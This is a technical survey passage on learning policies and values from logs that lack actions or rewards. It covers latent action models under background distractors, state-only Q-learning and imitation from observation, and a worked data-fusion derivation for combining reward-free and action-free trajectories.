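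The fourth assumption is weaker than it looks, because the theorem counts the border of a patch as part of the patch. Suppose a demonstrator always goes left on the western half of the map and right on the eastern half. The halves touch, so the assumption holds even though the demonstrator is deterministic. If both actions shared a code, the forward model would have to jump at the border, which the continuity requirement forbids. But a neural network can approximate a jump with a steep slope, so the requirement does little to prevent a shared code in practice.

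### Why discrete codes help, and what the theorem leaves out

The theorem helps explain why discrete codes often work well. A short list of codes cannot hold a copy of the next frame. Requiring continuity also forces a discrete code to stay constant, whereas a continuous code could drift gradually as the agent moved across the map. The theorem does not quite cover LAPO, because vector quantisation picks the nearest codebook entry and can switch abruptly between entries. Lachapelle conjectures that this could let a code change its meaning within a single patch.

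The assumption that $s' = g(s,a)$ is strong, and it fails in the original two-action example, where either action can lead to $x$ or $y$. With two codes, LAPO can assign one to every run that reaches $x$ and the other to every run that reaches $y$, which predicts the outcome perfectly. The codes then represent outcomes instead of actions. A planner using them would compute that it can reach $x$ every time, although the best real action reaches it 90% of the time. LAPO attributes as much of the change to the agent as the code can carry, unlike Schur's minimum-volume rule, which attributes as little as possible.

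The same assumption excludes unpredictable changes in the background. A fan turning at a steady speed is harmless if the input shows its motion, because the forward model can predict the fan without the code. But if a lamp switches on and off at random, two actions lead to four possible next frames. Four codes would describe them all, but going left would have one code with the lamp on and another with it off. With only two codes, the encoder can't capture both the action and the lamp, and as Misra and colleagues warned, it may describe the background instead of the agent if the background changes more.

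### The largest change wins

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, prove a version of this for linear models. The next observation is $o' = o + q + \epsilon$, where $q$ is the change the agent causes and $\epsilon$ is all other change. If neither depends on the current observation, training the linear version of LAPO is equivalent to principal component analysis of $q + \epsilon$, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose the agent's movement has variance 1, the background has variance 4 in another direction, and the code is a single number. Encoding the background leaves an error of 1 and encoding the action leaves an error of 4, so the code describes the background.

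In simulations with eight-dimensional actions, the latent code captured the actions first when other agents' movements had a quarter of the actions' variance. When those movements had four times the actions' variance, the code captured them first, and codes of every size included them. Sensor noise did little harm because it was spread evenly over 128 dimensions rather than concentrated in a few.

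Zhang and colleagues also found that the code contained less information about the action when the demonstrator was more predictable. As in Lachapelle's second counterexample, the forward model learns the predictable part of the behaviour, which leaves only the random part for the code. Expert videos may therefore be poor data for learning what the actions are, even though they show good behaviour.

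In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove that in such a linear model, if the background varies in every direction, the best-fitting code always contains information about the next background. They also tested LAPA, which is not linear, on pairs of videos that show two different robots making the same movement. The encoder received the current frame with the first robot and the next frame with the second. The forward model then predicted the next frame from this code and the same current frame. The prediction looked more like the second robot than the first, which shows that the code had carried over part of the next frame's appearance as well as the movement.

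### Tests with moving backgrounds

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how distractors affect policies for four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk. Each body had 5,000 trajectories, of which up to 128, or about 2.5%, had recorded actions. The distractors were 60 background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour. A score of 1 means that a policy does as well as one cloned from all the true actions.

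LAPO did worse than cloning the few labelled trajectories directly. Nikulin and colleagues modified it so that the encoder compared frames up to ten steps apart and the forward model predicted compressed features instead of pixels. They also enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, removed its quantisation, and shifted and rotated the training images. Together these changes made the true actions eight times easier to predict from the codes with a linear probe, which is a simple regression. The policies improved by a factor of two at most and were only slightly better than direct cloning.

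The larger code improved the probe score because it described nearly everything that changed, including the action. But using it means giving up on a code that contains only the action, and the policy then has to predict thousands of numbers that mostly describe the background.

Nikulin and colleagues got much better results by also using the labelled trajectories that the decoder already needs in the first stage, to train the code to predict the true action. The average score rose to 0.44. An inverse dynamics model trained only on the labels was less accurate on new background videos, presumably because its training data contained fewer backgrounds. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough to bias the code towards the actions. *LAFP* (2026) cites several studies in which labels for about 10% of the data significantly improved imitation.

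Even with labels, the encoder kept enough information to reconstruct the background videos. When the videos showed three of the bodies and the labels came from the fourth, the resulting policy was no better than one cloned from the labels alone.

### Why some remedies work better than others

Lee and colleagues explain the benefit of labels with a bound. Suppose the model also learns to predict some target $y$ from the code through a linear map $W$. Let $z$ and $\tilde z$ be the codes for the same movement in front of two different backgrounds. Then, in their linear setting,

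$$E\big[\|W(z-\tilde z)\|^2\big] \;\le\; 6L + 3\eta$$

where $L$ is the average squared error in predicting $y$, and $\eta$ is the largest squared change in $y$ that a different background can cause. If $y$ is the true action, $\eta$ is zero, so accurate prediction forces the two codes to agree. However, they only have to agree in the directions that $W$ uses. A target of seven numbers constrains at most seven directions of a 128-number code, and the others can still describe the background. This fits what Nikulin and colleagues saw in their reconstructions.

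Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves, is an easier target to obtain because software can compute it from any video. Lee and colleagues assume that the background hardly affects it, which is plausible only if the camera and background are nearly still or their motion is filtered out. *LAOF* (2025) reports that adding flow improved on LAPO, though later comparisons have been less favourable. The paper also reports that, on each benchmark, the flow software whose output correlated more strongly with the true actions led to the better policy.

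Another approach is to give the model the agent's location. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, use image-segmentation software to follow the agent through the video, starting from a box around it in the first frame. Their method, MaskLAM, is LAPO with a forward model that has to predict only the agent's pixels, so describing the background no longer reduces the error. The table shows the resulting policies' performance as a percentage of the expert's. The distractors on the simulated bodies were milder than in Nikulin and colleagues' tests, with four background videos instead of 60.

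| Method | Extra information in the first stage | Bodies, plain | Bodies, distractors | Robot arm, plain | Robot arm, distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAPO | None | 24% | 8% | 85% | 64% |
| Flow prediction (LAOF) | Optical flow and agent masks | 7% | 9% | 72% | 58% |
| Object slots | A division of the image into objects | 13% | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| MaskLAM | Agent masks from software | 49% | 36% | 83% | 83% |
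| Label supervision | 128,000 true actions | 61% | 57% | 73% | 78% |

Masks provided much of the benefit of labels on the simulated bodies and slightly outperformed them on the robot arm. When distractors were present, MaskLAM needed only 2,000 decoder labels to come close to its best performance on the robot arm, while LAPO needed nearly a hundred times as many. On the simulated bodies, LAPO did not produce a useful policy with any number of decoder labels that Fechner and colleagues tried.

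A mask shows which part of the image the agent controls, which the video alone could not reveal in Misra and colleagues' switch problem. It does not show which of the agent's movements are deliberate. Fechner and colleagues give the example of a commuter on an escalator, who moves through the image with or without taking a step.

The table also shows that LAPO reached only 24% on the simulated bodies without distractors. Fechner and colleagues suspect that part of the code still encodes the background in plain scenes.

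### Do the codes need to be actions?

*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 41 design choices on three sets of simulated robot-arm tasks. Plain LAPO had the highest average success rate of seven ways to learn codes, at 73.3%. Adding optical flow, as in the LAOF paper, of which Bu was also first author, lowered the rate to 69.1%. These datasets contain little of the unrelated motion that makes LAPO fail elsewhere, so the result does not contradict the distractor experiments.

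The runner-up averaged 72.8%, within a percentage point of LAPO, although its codes describe only the change between frames. It computes general-purpose image features for two successive frames, subtracts one set from the other and compresses the difference. It has no forward model that predicts the next frame from the current one and the code. The averages cover five ways of using the codes. In some, the codes only prepare a large network for later training, and in others the network also predicts codes when it controls the robot. All five also train on real robot actions, so a rough description of movement can be useful even if it does not identify the actions.

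Bu and colleagues also found that linear-probe-style tests, in which a small network predicts real actions from the codes, were a weak guide to the robot's performance. Fechner and colleagues' results on the simulated bodies with distractors are consistent with this. Codes from MaskLAM with perfect masks predicted the true actions slightly better than codes trained with labels, but the resulting policy reached 38% of the expert's performance, compared with 57% for the label-trained policy. A probe can show that the code contains the action, but the policy also has to predict everything else in the code.

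Experimental results for discrete codes are mixed. Bu and colleagues found that discrete codes worked best when the robot started from unfamiliar positions, with a success rate of 51.7% against 44.5% for unrestricted codes, but worst of five options on two-armed tasks. Nikulin and colleagues found that discrete codes reduced performance even without distractors. Lachapelle's theorem assumes a finite set of actions, like the buttons of a game controller. Joint torques vary continuously, so a short list of codes has to give some different torques the same code. How much this matters depends on the precision the task needs.

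Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained models on ordinary internet videos, which have no common agent and no fixed list of actions. With discrete codes, the models predicted the next frame little better than with no code. Continuous codes, restricted by added noise or a penalty on large values, could represent events such as a person entering a room.

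Garrido and colleagues tested whether these codes copied the next frame by joining unrelated videos together. The prediction error at least doubled at the cuts, so the codes could not hold a whole new scene. They may still have room for the appearance of one robot, so this result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding.

The codes described movement at a particular place in the picture. When Garrido and colleagues applied the code for a man walking left to a video of a flying ball, the ball moved left. In a video of two people, the code moved only the person closest to where the man had been. The same robot command therefore needs a different code when the camera moves, which violates Lachapelle's second property.

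Garrido and colleagues dealt with this by training a small controller on robot data with recorded actions. The controller maps a real command and the recent frames to the matching code. When trained without the frames, it learned to output a code that produced no movement. With the frames, it allowed the video model to plan simple arm movements about as well as a similar model trained on recorded actions from the start.

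## Learning values and policies over states instead of actions

Latent action methods replace each missing action with a code. A learner can instead define its values and policies over states alone and choose real actions later.

### The value of the behaviour policy

The behaviour policy's value satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(s) = E\big[r + \gamma V(s') \mid s\big]$$

where the average is over whatever followed $s$ in the log. No action appears in it, because the recorded frequencies already average over the agent's choices. A log of states, rewards and next states therefore identifies this value. In the two-action example it is 0.55.

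The values of $x$ and $y$ show that $x$ is the better state, but not which action leads there, so they are not enough to improve on the behaviour policy. Ranking states by their value under that policy can also give the wrong order. Suppose an agent could enter either $s$ or a state $u$ that always earns 0.6. Under the behaviour policy, $u$ has a higher value than $s$, although an agent that knew to take L would earn 0.9 from $s$.

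Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022), in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience*, study when Q-learning can find the optimal value without the true actions. If every transition gets the same label, Q-learning learns the behaviour policy's value instead. They prove that it finds the optimal value if the labels refine the true actions, meaning that in each state, every label has exactly the effects of some true action and every true action has at least one label. For example, randomly relabelling the action L as "L1" or "L2" is harmless.

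Other labels give wrong values. If half of the labels in the two-action log are correct and the rest are random, 75% of the runs labelled L took L and 25% took R, and the best value appears to be 0.725. Using the outcomes as labels, as LAPO can do in this example, makes the best value appear to be 1. We cannot tell from a log without actions which labelling is a refinement unless we assume that the world is deterministic. In that case, each distinct transition is the effect of a real action, so the outcomes can serve as labels.

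Chang and colleagues get their labels from a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and a discrete code, much as LAPO does. In a small grid world, values learned with these labels had a rank correlation of 0.985 with values learned from the true actions. When every transition had the same label, the correlation was 0.093.

### Values over pairs of states

Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*, drop the labels and attach values directly to transitions:

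$$Q(s,s') = r(s,s') + \gamma \max_{s''} Q(s',s'')$$

The maximum in the update for $Q(s,s')$ is over the states that can follow $s'$. The agent picks the next state with the highest value and asks an inverse dynamics model for an action that leads there. Edwards and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world the best $Q(s,s')$ equals the best $Q(s,a)$. In that setting, the state version has the advantage that two actions with the same effect share one value, and only the inverse dynamics model needs retraining if someone rewires the controls.

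When transitions are random, taking the maximum over next states wrongly assumes that the agent can choose which one it reaches. In the two-action example, $Q(s,x) = 1$ and $Q(s,y) = 0$, so $s$ appears to be worth 1.0, while the best action is worth 0.9. If L and R reached $x$ only 10% and 5% of the time, the best action would be worth 0.1, but $s$ would still appear to be worth 1.0, and an agent that relied on this value would turn down a certain reward of 0.5 to enter $s$. Edwards and colleagues saw the same error in a grid world where the agent's moves were completely random. The learned values were close to those for a world with no randomness.

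A softer rule replaces the maximum with an expectile, a weighted average that moves from the mean to the maximum as a setting $\tau$ goes from 0.5 to 1. For a log in which $x$ follows 55% of the time, $\tau = 0.5$ gives 0.55 and $\tau = 0.9$ gives 0.92. A $\tau$ of about 0.88 gives the correct value of 0.9. But the same log could come from a world in which both actions reach $x$ 55% of the time, and there the correct setting is 0.5. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) avoids this problem by first averaging over next states, then taking the expectile over actions only, which requires recorded actions. *HIQL* (2023), which introduced the two-level method that Sobal and colleagues used in their navigation tests, uses the action-free version and acknowledges that it may overestimate values in random environments.

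### Discretised state policies

In *Action-Free Offline-to-Online RL via Discretised State Policies*, Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2026) train a state policy from a log that contains only states, rewards and next states. The policy recommends how the state should change, and they later use it to speed up learning in the environment.

The obvious design, a network that outputs the desired next state as a list of continuous numbers, did very badly in tests by Neggatu and colleagues. One likely reason is that states change little in a single step, so a prediction error that is small compared with the state can be large compared with the change. Predicting the difference $s' - s$ should avoid that, but it also did poorly on most datasets. The researchers attribute the failures to continuous regression being unstable and overfitting. On several datasets, the predicted direction of change was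 about as inaccurate as a random policy's.

They instead predict only whether each state variable rises, falls or stays about the same. They first rescale the variables to have the same spread. The target, $\Delta s$, has one entry per variable, which is 1 if the variable rises by more than a small threshold $\epsilon$, −1 if it falls by more than $\epsilon$, and 0 otherwise.

With three options for each of a robot's 78 state variables, there are $3^{78}$, or about $10^{37}$, possible combinations of changes. The algorithm, OSO-DecQN, avoids searching them all by making $Q(s,\Delta s)$ the average of 78 separate functions, one per variable. It can then find the best combination by picking the best option for each variable.

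This can produce combinations that no action could bring about, so OSO-DecQN adds a penalty to its training loss:

$$\log \sum_{\Delta} \exp Q(s,\Delta) - Q(s,\Delta s)$$

The penalty raises the values of recorded changes relative to all others, as conservative Q-learning does for actions. But because $Q$ is an average over variables, the penalty splits into a separate term for each variable, so it cannot rule out an unrecorded combination of changes that are each common. For example, if a cart on a diagonal track always moves north-east or south-west, the penalty does not discourage a recommendation to go north-west.

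The table shows average returns, where an expert scores about 100. The first four result columns are for imitation methods, and the last two are for methods that use the rewards.

| Data | Cloning with true actions | Imitating $s'$ | Imitating $s'-s$ | Imitating $\Delta s$ | OSO-DecQN without the penalty | OSO-DecQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium | 51.5 | 3.5 | 31.4 | 47.5 | 1.2 | 55.8 |
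| Hopper, medium-expert | 51.3 | 2.9 | 15.6 | 51.9 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 23.5 | 6.4 | −0.3 | 37.5 | −0.4 | 84.8 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 60.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 54.7 | −1.6 | 87.8 |
| Quadruped, medium-expert | 63.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 84.7 | 0.2 | 91.2 |

Imitating the discretised changes worked about as well as cloning the true actions, and learning from the rewards improved on both. But a state policy doesn't output actions a robot can execute, so to get these scores, Neggatu and colleagues translated its recommendations into actions with an inverse dynamics model of expert quality, which they trained separately for this analysis. The scores therefore show that the recommendations were good, but they don't show that the log alone was enough to act on them.

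In the intended use, the agent trains its own inverse dynamics model from scratch as it interacts with the environment. At each step, with probability $\beta$, it takes the action this model predicts for the recommended state change. Otherwise it follows its own policy, which an ordinary online algorithm trains at the same time. Both kinds of step go into the same replay buffer.

Over a million steps of interaction, agents with this guidance generally learned faster and ended with better policies than agents using the online algorithm alone. The gain was smallest on the hopper, which the online algorithm learns quickly without guidance. On the quadruped, which has 78 state variables, the gain came mainly early in training. An earlier method that guides the agent with a transformer did worse than unguided learning in all three environments where Neggatu and colleagues compared them.

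They expect guidance to weaken when the dynamics are discontinuous, or when several very different actions produce the same change but their average does not. Their theorem bounds the loss from discretising by a term proportional to $\sqrt{M}/k$, for $M$ state variables and $k$ bins per variable, which is a weak guarantee with three bins. The luck problem also remains, since the algorithm still favours the changes that were followed by the most reward, whether or not the agent could have caused them.

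### Logged states as a map for exploration

Song, Bagnell and Singh (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone*, need even less from the log. The log contains only a collection of states for each time step, with no rewards, actions, or record of which state followed which. The learner can also interact with the environment, and it uses the log to identify which states are worth visiting.

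How useful such a log is depends on the kind of interaction. With reset access, as in some simulators, the learner can place the environment in any state it likes. With trace access, it has to start every run from the beginning, like a real robot. Reset access makes the problem easy for an older algorithm, policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP):

1. For the last time step, draw states from the log, reset the environment to them and try random actions. Learn which action earns the most in each state.
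2. Move back one time step. Again reset to logged states and try random actions, but now follow the policy already learned for the later steps until the run ends.
3. Repeat until the first time step.

This approach works if the log covers the states a good policy would visit. Chance outcomes do not mislead the learner, because it tries each action itself and averages the results.

With trace access, the learner has to reach the logged states by acting from the start of an episode. Song and colleagues' algorithm, FOOBAR, first learns a policy that reproduces the log's distribution of states at each time step. It then runs PSDP, following this first policy from the start wherever PSDP would reset the environment. Reproducing the distribution exactly could take a number of samples that grows with the number of states, so FOOBAR reduces only the differences that would affect the value estimates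 PSDP uses later.

This is possible only if some policy could have produced the log's states, a condition called admissibility. In the two-action example, a policy can reach $x$ in 20% to 90% of runs, so a log in which $x$ makes up 55% of the final states is admissible. If most of the failures are deleted, so that $x$ makes up 95%, the log is no longer admissible. Song and colleagues note that filtering and data augmentation can both make a log inadmissible.

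Song and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that inadmissible logs make trace access much harder than reset access. The first is a deterministic problem with $A$ actions and $H$ steps, in which the log covers the best policy with a coefficient of only 2. Unless the learner collects on the order of $A^H$ runs, its own final states will differ from the logged ones by at least half of the distribution. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about a million runs, while a learner with reset access needs a number of samples proportional to $A$. In the second problem, the policy that best matches the log's distribution never visits some of the states on the best policy's path. They stress that neither result proves that trace access is harder. The first result concerns reproducing the log, the second concerns one way of imitating it, and another algorithm might need to do neither.

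For admissible logs, they prove that FOOBAR comes within $\epsilon$ of any covered policy using on the order of

$$\frac{C^2 H^5 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples in each of its two phases, up to logarithmic factors. Here $C$ is that policy's concentrability coefficient, computed over states alone. The proof also assumes a form of Bellman completeness and a function class that contains the Q-function of every deterministic policy. PSDP with reset access needs the same order of samples, so under these conditions the lack of resets costs little. The learned policy can be much better than the recorded behaviour, since it only has to find the good states somewhere in the log.

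Song and colleagues tested FOOBAR on a combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions per step, where a single wrong action ruins the run. Random exploration would take about $10^{100}$ runs to earn its first reward. With 2,000 logged states per step, FOOBAR solved the lock using somewhat more samples than a method whose log included actions and rewards, and far fewer than a method with no log. It also succeeded on a simulated hand that hammers a nail, but the first phase took ten times as many samples as the second.

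They then made the log inadmissible on a ten-step lock. In one test, the share of good states grew from step to step. No policy could achieve this, but FOOBAR still found the best policy. In another test, they used the construction from their second hardness result. FOOBAR never succeeded, while PSDP with resets matched the best policy.

### Imitating an expert's states

If the recorded agent is an expert, a learner can try to visit the same states. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta et al., 2025) surveys methods of this kind. Matching how often the expert visits each state is not enough, because an agent that walks clockwise around a circular track visits the same places as one that walks anticlockwise. Most methods therefore match transitions, meaning pairs of successive states.

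Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, work out exactly how much this loses compared with matching states and actions. Write $\rho_\pi$ for the imitator's visit frequencies and $\rho_E$ for the expert's. Both act in the same environment, so $\rho(s,a,s') = \rho(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$ for each of them, and $P$ cancels from the ratio:

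$$\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a,s')}{\rho_E(s,a,s')} = \log\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}$$

We can also split the same ratio into the transition and the action given the transition:

$$\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a,s')}{\rho_E(s,a,s')} = \log\frac{\rho_\pi(s,s')}{\rho_E(s,s')} + \log\frac{\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s')}{\rho_E(a \mid s,s')}$$

Averaging both over the imitator's behaviour turns each term into a Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$:

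$$D\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\big) - D\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\big) = D\big(\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(a \mid s,s')\big)$$

The right side is the disagreement between the two agents' ideal inverse dynamics models. In the two-action example, suppose the expert takes L half the time and the imitator takes it a tenth of the time. Their state-action frequencies differ by 0.37 and their transition frequencies by 0.16. The remaining 0.21 is the disagreement about which action produced each transition.

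The gap vanishes when only one action can produce each transition, because both models then predict that action with certainty. When the gap doesn't vanish, an imitator can match every transition and still act differently from the expert. Suppose a third action led to $x$ 55% of the time. An imitator that always took it would produce the same transitions as the expert's coin flip between L and R. Both agents would earn the same reward if rewards depended only on the states, but the difference would matter if the third action used more energy or wore out the motor.

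Yang and colleagues tested this in a grid world by adding redundant ways to make the same move, such as walking and jumping. Matching transitions did as well as matching states and actions when there was one way to make each move, but fell further behind as they added more. Their method also encourages the imitator to vary its actions and states, which limits the disagreement without revealing the expert's actions. This raised the return on a simulated four-legged robot from −1,415 to 2,800, compared with 5,509 for a method given the expert's actions. All of these methods learn by interacting with the environment.

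### Offline imitation with a second dataset

To imitate an expert's states from fixed data, the learner needs a second dataset that shows what actions do. Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets*, combine a few action-free expert trajectories with background data that include actions and may be of any quality. Their method, DILO, learns a function $V(s,s')$ that measures how much moving from $s$ to $s'$ helps the agent follow the expert's transitions from then on. Training $V$ requires only sequences of three successive states, so DILO can use both datasets. It then clones the actions in the background data, weighting each by $e^{\tau V(s,s')}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour moves with high $V$.

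These weights depend on where an action happened to lead, so luck matters here too. If the background agent in the two-action example chooses by coin flip and DILO gives weight only to moves that reach $x$, DILO copies L 82% of the time and R 18%, and the resulting policy earns 0.77 instead of 0.9.

On a real robot arm that plays air hockey, DILO hit a moving puck back in 9 of 10 attempts. SMODICE, which gets its rewards from a classifier much as ORIL does, succeeded in 4, and cloning from inferred actions succeeded in none.

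The background data in DILO's simulated tests usually contained some unmarked expert runs. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) varied the number of these runs. Its method, TGE, trains a generative model on the background data and uses the model's internal features to compare 32-step stretches of behaviour. The reward for a stretch falls gradually with its distance from the nearest expert stretches, so even poor behaviour gets a graded score. An offline algorithm then learns from these rewards. Every method in the table except cloning, which copies the background data, used one expert trajectory without actions.

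| Robot, with medium background data | Hidden expert runs | Cloning | DILO | TGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 200 | 45.5 | 102.5 | 109.6 |
| Hopper | 30 | 50.7 | 38.1 | 97.2 |
| Hopper | None | 46.3 | 48.7 | 67.9 |
| Walker | 200 | 59.7 | 108.5 | 109.0 |
| Walker | 30 | 61.6 | 70.2 | 108.0 |
| Walker | None | 65.6 | 69.7 | 84.6 |

TGE's large lead with 30 expert runs comes partly from the newer offline algorithm used with its rewards. With implicit Q-learning instead, TGE reached only 62.0 on the hopper and 77.2 on the walker. The hopper score without any expert runs is also hard to attribute to the expert's trajectory, since Li and colleagues' agents scored 94.0 on medium hopper data with every reward set to zero, although they used a different algorithm and carefully tuned pessimism.

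Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Value from Observations*, question whether hiding expert runs in the background data makes a good test, because the task then becomes mostly sorting good runs from bad. They instead built background datasets from single policies of varying skill, with no separate group of expert runs. SMODICE and DILO rarely improved on these data.

Their own method, VfO, uses the fact that evaluating a policy needs no actions. It gives every expert transition a reward of 1 and every background transition a reward of 0, then learns one state-value function from both datasets, as if a single agent had produced them. A state gets a high value if it tends to lead to states the expert visits. VfO then clones the background actions, giving more weight to those that led to higher values than expected. On two of four simulated robots, it came close to an offline method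 that had the true rewards. On mixtures of expert and random runs, DILO did better instead. It usually reached the expert's level once about 200 of the 1,000 background runs came from the expert, while VfO did worse than cloning the background data.

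## Combining trajectories that lack rewards with trajectories that lack actions

DILO and VfO pair an expert's action-free trajectories with other data that include actions, and they rely on the expert's skill to show what is worth doing. Recorded rewards could show this without an expert. Suppose set A contains states and actions but no rewards, and set B contains states and rewards but no actions. For example, a hospital may chart every treatment but never follow up with its patients, while a patient registry tracks conditions and recoveries but not treatments. No trajectory is complete, so the learner has less information than in Zheng and colleagues' SS-ORL setting, where some trajectories are complete and the rest lack only actions.

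### When the reward depends only on the states

If the reward depends only on the state before and after each step, the two sets supply different parts of the Q-function:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

A gives the transition function $P$, and B gives the reward function $r$. In the two-action example, A shows that L leads to $x$ 90% of the time and R leads to $x$ 20% of the time. B shows that $x$ earns 1 and $y$ earns 0. Combining them gives $Q(s,L) = 0.9$ and $Q(s,R) = 0.2$, although neither dataset alone is enough to rank the actions. The result does not depend on which policy generated B or how well that policy performed.

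This works wherever A covers the actions that the target policy takes and B covers the transitions that follow. More data in A improves the estimate of $P$ but does not reduce the reward error, which depends on B. Similarly, extra reward-free data cannot shrink the second term of the PDS bound.

### When the reward depends on the action

Some rewards depend on the action itself. A drug can have side effects that the next lab result does not show, and a robot's movement can waste energy without changing where the robot ends up. Suppose the reward is now 1 for R and 0 for L, whatever state follows, and the agent in B chooses by coin flip. The average reward in B is then $0.10/0.55 \approx 0.18$ after $x$ and $0.40/0.45 \approx 0.89$ after $y$, because most runs that reach $y$ come from R.

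A contains no rewards, but it helps to work out which actions earned the rewards in B. The derivation below is worked out here and does not come from a published theorem, though each step is standard:

1. Estimate $P(s' \mid s,a)$ from A.
2. Find the policy $\pi_B$ of the agent in B by solving $p_B(s' \mid s) = \sum_a P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_B(a \mid s)$, where $p_B(s' \mid s)$ are the transition frequencies in B.
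3. Use Bayes' rule to get $p_B(a \mid s,s')$, the probability of each action given the transition.
4. Find the rewards by solving $m(s,s') = \sum_a p_B(a \mid s,s')\,r(s,a)$, where $m(s,s')$ is the average reward in B after each transition.

In the example, step 2 gives $0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.55$, so the agent took L half the time. By step 3, L accounts for 82% of the runs to $x$ and 11% of the runs to $y$. Step 4 is then

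$$0.82\,r(L) + 0.18\,r(R) = 0.18, \qquad 0.11\,r(L) + 0.89\,r(R) = 0.89$$

and the solution is $r(L) = 0$ and $r(R) = 1$.

To see when this works in general, multiply the equation in step 4 by $p_B(s' \mid s)$:

$$p_B(s' \mid s)\,m(s,s') = \sum_a P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\pi_B(a \mid s)\,r(s,a)\big]$$

The coefficients are the same as in step 2, so both systems have exactly one solution if the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no action's distribution is a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights. This requires at least as many possible next states as actions. Dividing the second solution by the first gives $r(s,a)$ for every action that the agent in B sometimes took.

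The method fails if both actions have the same effect on the next state. If L and R each led to $x$ 55% of the time, the average reward in B would be 0.5 after either state. A world where L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0 would produce the same two datasets, and L is the better action in that world. Actions with identical effects were harmless in Schur's setting because the learner could take either one, but here their rewards can differ.

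When the two actions have nearly identical effects, the problem is solvable in principle but not in practice. Suppose L and R led to $x$ 56% and 54% of the time. Even if we knew $\pi_B$ exactly, an error of 0.01 in the average reward after $x$ would move the estimated difference between the two actions' rewards by about 0.5. With the original probabilities, the same error would move it by 0.014.

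### What the derivation assumes

Both sets must come from environments with the same dynamics. If L reached $x$ only 70% of the time in B's environment, the learner would estimate that the agent took L in 36% of runs instead of 50%. It would then estimate R's reward as 0.78 instead of 1.

Both sets must also record the full state, even when rewards depend only on states. Suppose half of all patients are robust and the rest are frail, but neither set records which. Robust patients receive a reward of 1 and frail ones 0, whatever their treatment. L leads to $x$ for all robust patients and 80% of frail ones, and R does so for 30% and 10%. The overall rates are still 90% and 20%, so A looks the same as before. In B, patients who reach $x$ have a higher average reward because more of them are robust. Combining the sets gives a value of 0.57 for L and 0.43 for R, although the true value of both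 treatments is 0.5.

The last assumption is that the reward is independent of the next state given the state and action. If the reward is 1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, as in the original example, step 4 returns rewards of 1.26 for L and −0.16 for R. Both are outside the possible range, which is a clear sign that an assumption has failed.

Other violations can't be detected in the data. Average rewards of 0.18 and 0.89 would also arise if the reward depended only on the next state and equaled 1 in 18% of transitions to $x$ and 89% of transitions to $y$. L's expected reward would then be 0.25 and R's 0.75, instead of 0 and 1. If we assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let them depend on both the action and the next state, the two datasets together imply that L's expected reward is between 0 and 0.3 and R's is between 0.7 and 1. R is the better action in all of these cases, even though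 its value is only partially identified. When there are more next states than actions, step 4 has more equations than unknowns, and if the equations contradict one another, some assumption is false.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians have studied this kind of problem for decades under the names data combination and data fusion. In *Doubly Robust Regression Analysis for Data Fusion*, Evans, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe it as an extreme form of missing data in which the chance of a complete record is zero. This rules out the kind of weighting that Wang and colleagues used for patients who left hospital early, because it would require dividing by zero. Evans and colleagues instead require every value of the shared variables to have some chance of appearing in each source. For trajectories, the shared variables are $s$ and $s'$.

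Much of the older work, known as statistical matching, assumes that the two variables that never appear together are independent given the shared ones. In our terms, this means the reward depends only on the states $s$ and $s'$, not on the action. Evans and colleagues consider this assumption untenable in many applications, because the link between the two variables is often what the researcher wants to measure.

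The closest published result for action-dependent rewards is in *Calibrated regression estimation using empirical likelihood under data fusion* by Li, Luo and Xu (2022). They assume that one of the shared variables affects the outcome only through its association with the other variables, and that it satisfies a completeness condition. If the outcome is the reward and the shared variable is the next state, the first assumption means that the reward is independent of $s'$ given $s$ and $a$. The second corresponds to linear independence. They note that Ridder and Moffitt, in *The Econometrics of Data Combination*, had proposed similar assumptions for variables with finitely many values.

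However, Li, Luo and Xu also assume that the missing variable has the same distribution in both sources, given the shared variables. For trajectories, this would mean an inverse dynamics model trained on A is correct for B, which is generally false when the two agents have different policies. If the agent in A took L one time in ten, using A's model in step 4 would give rewards of −1.29 for L and 0.92 for R. Step 2 avoids this by working out the policy in B separately, but it requires assuming that the dynamics are the same.

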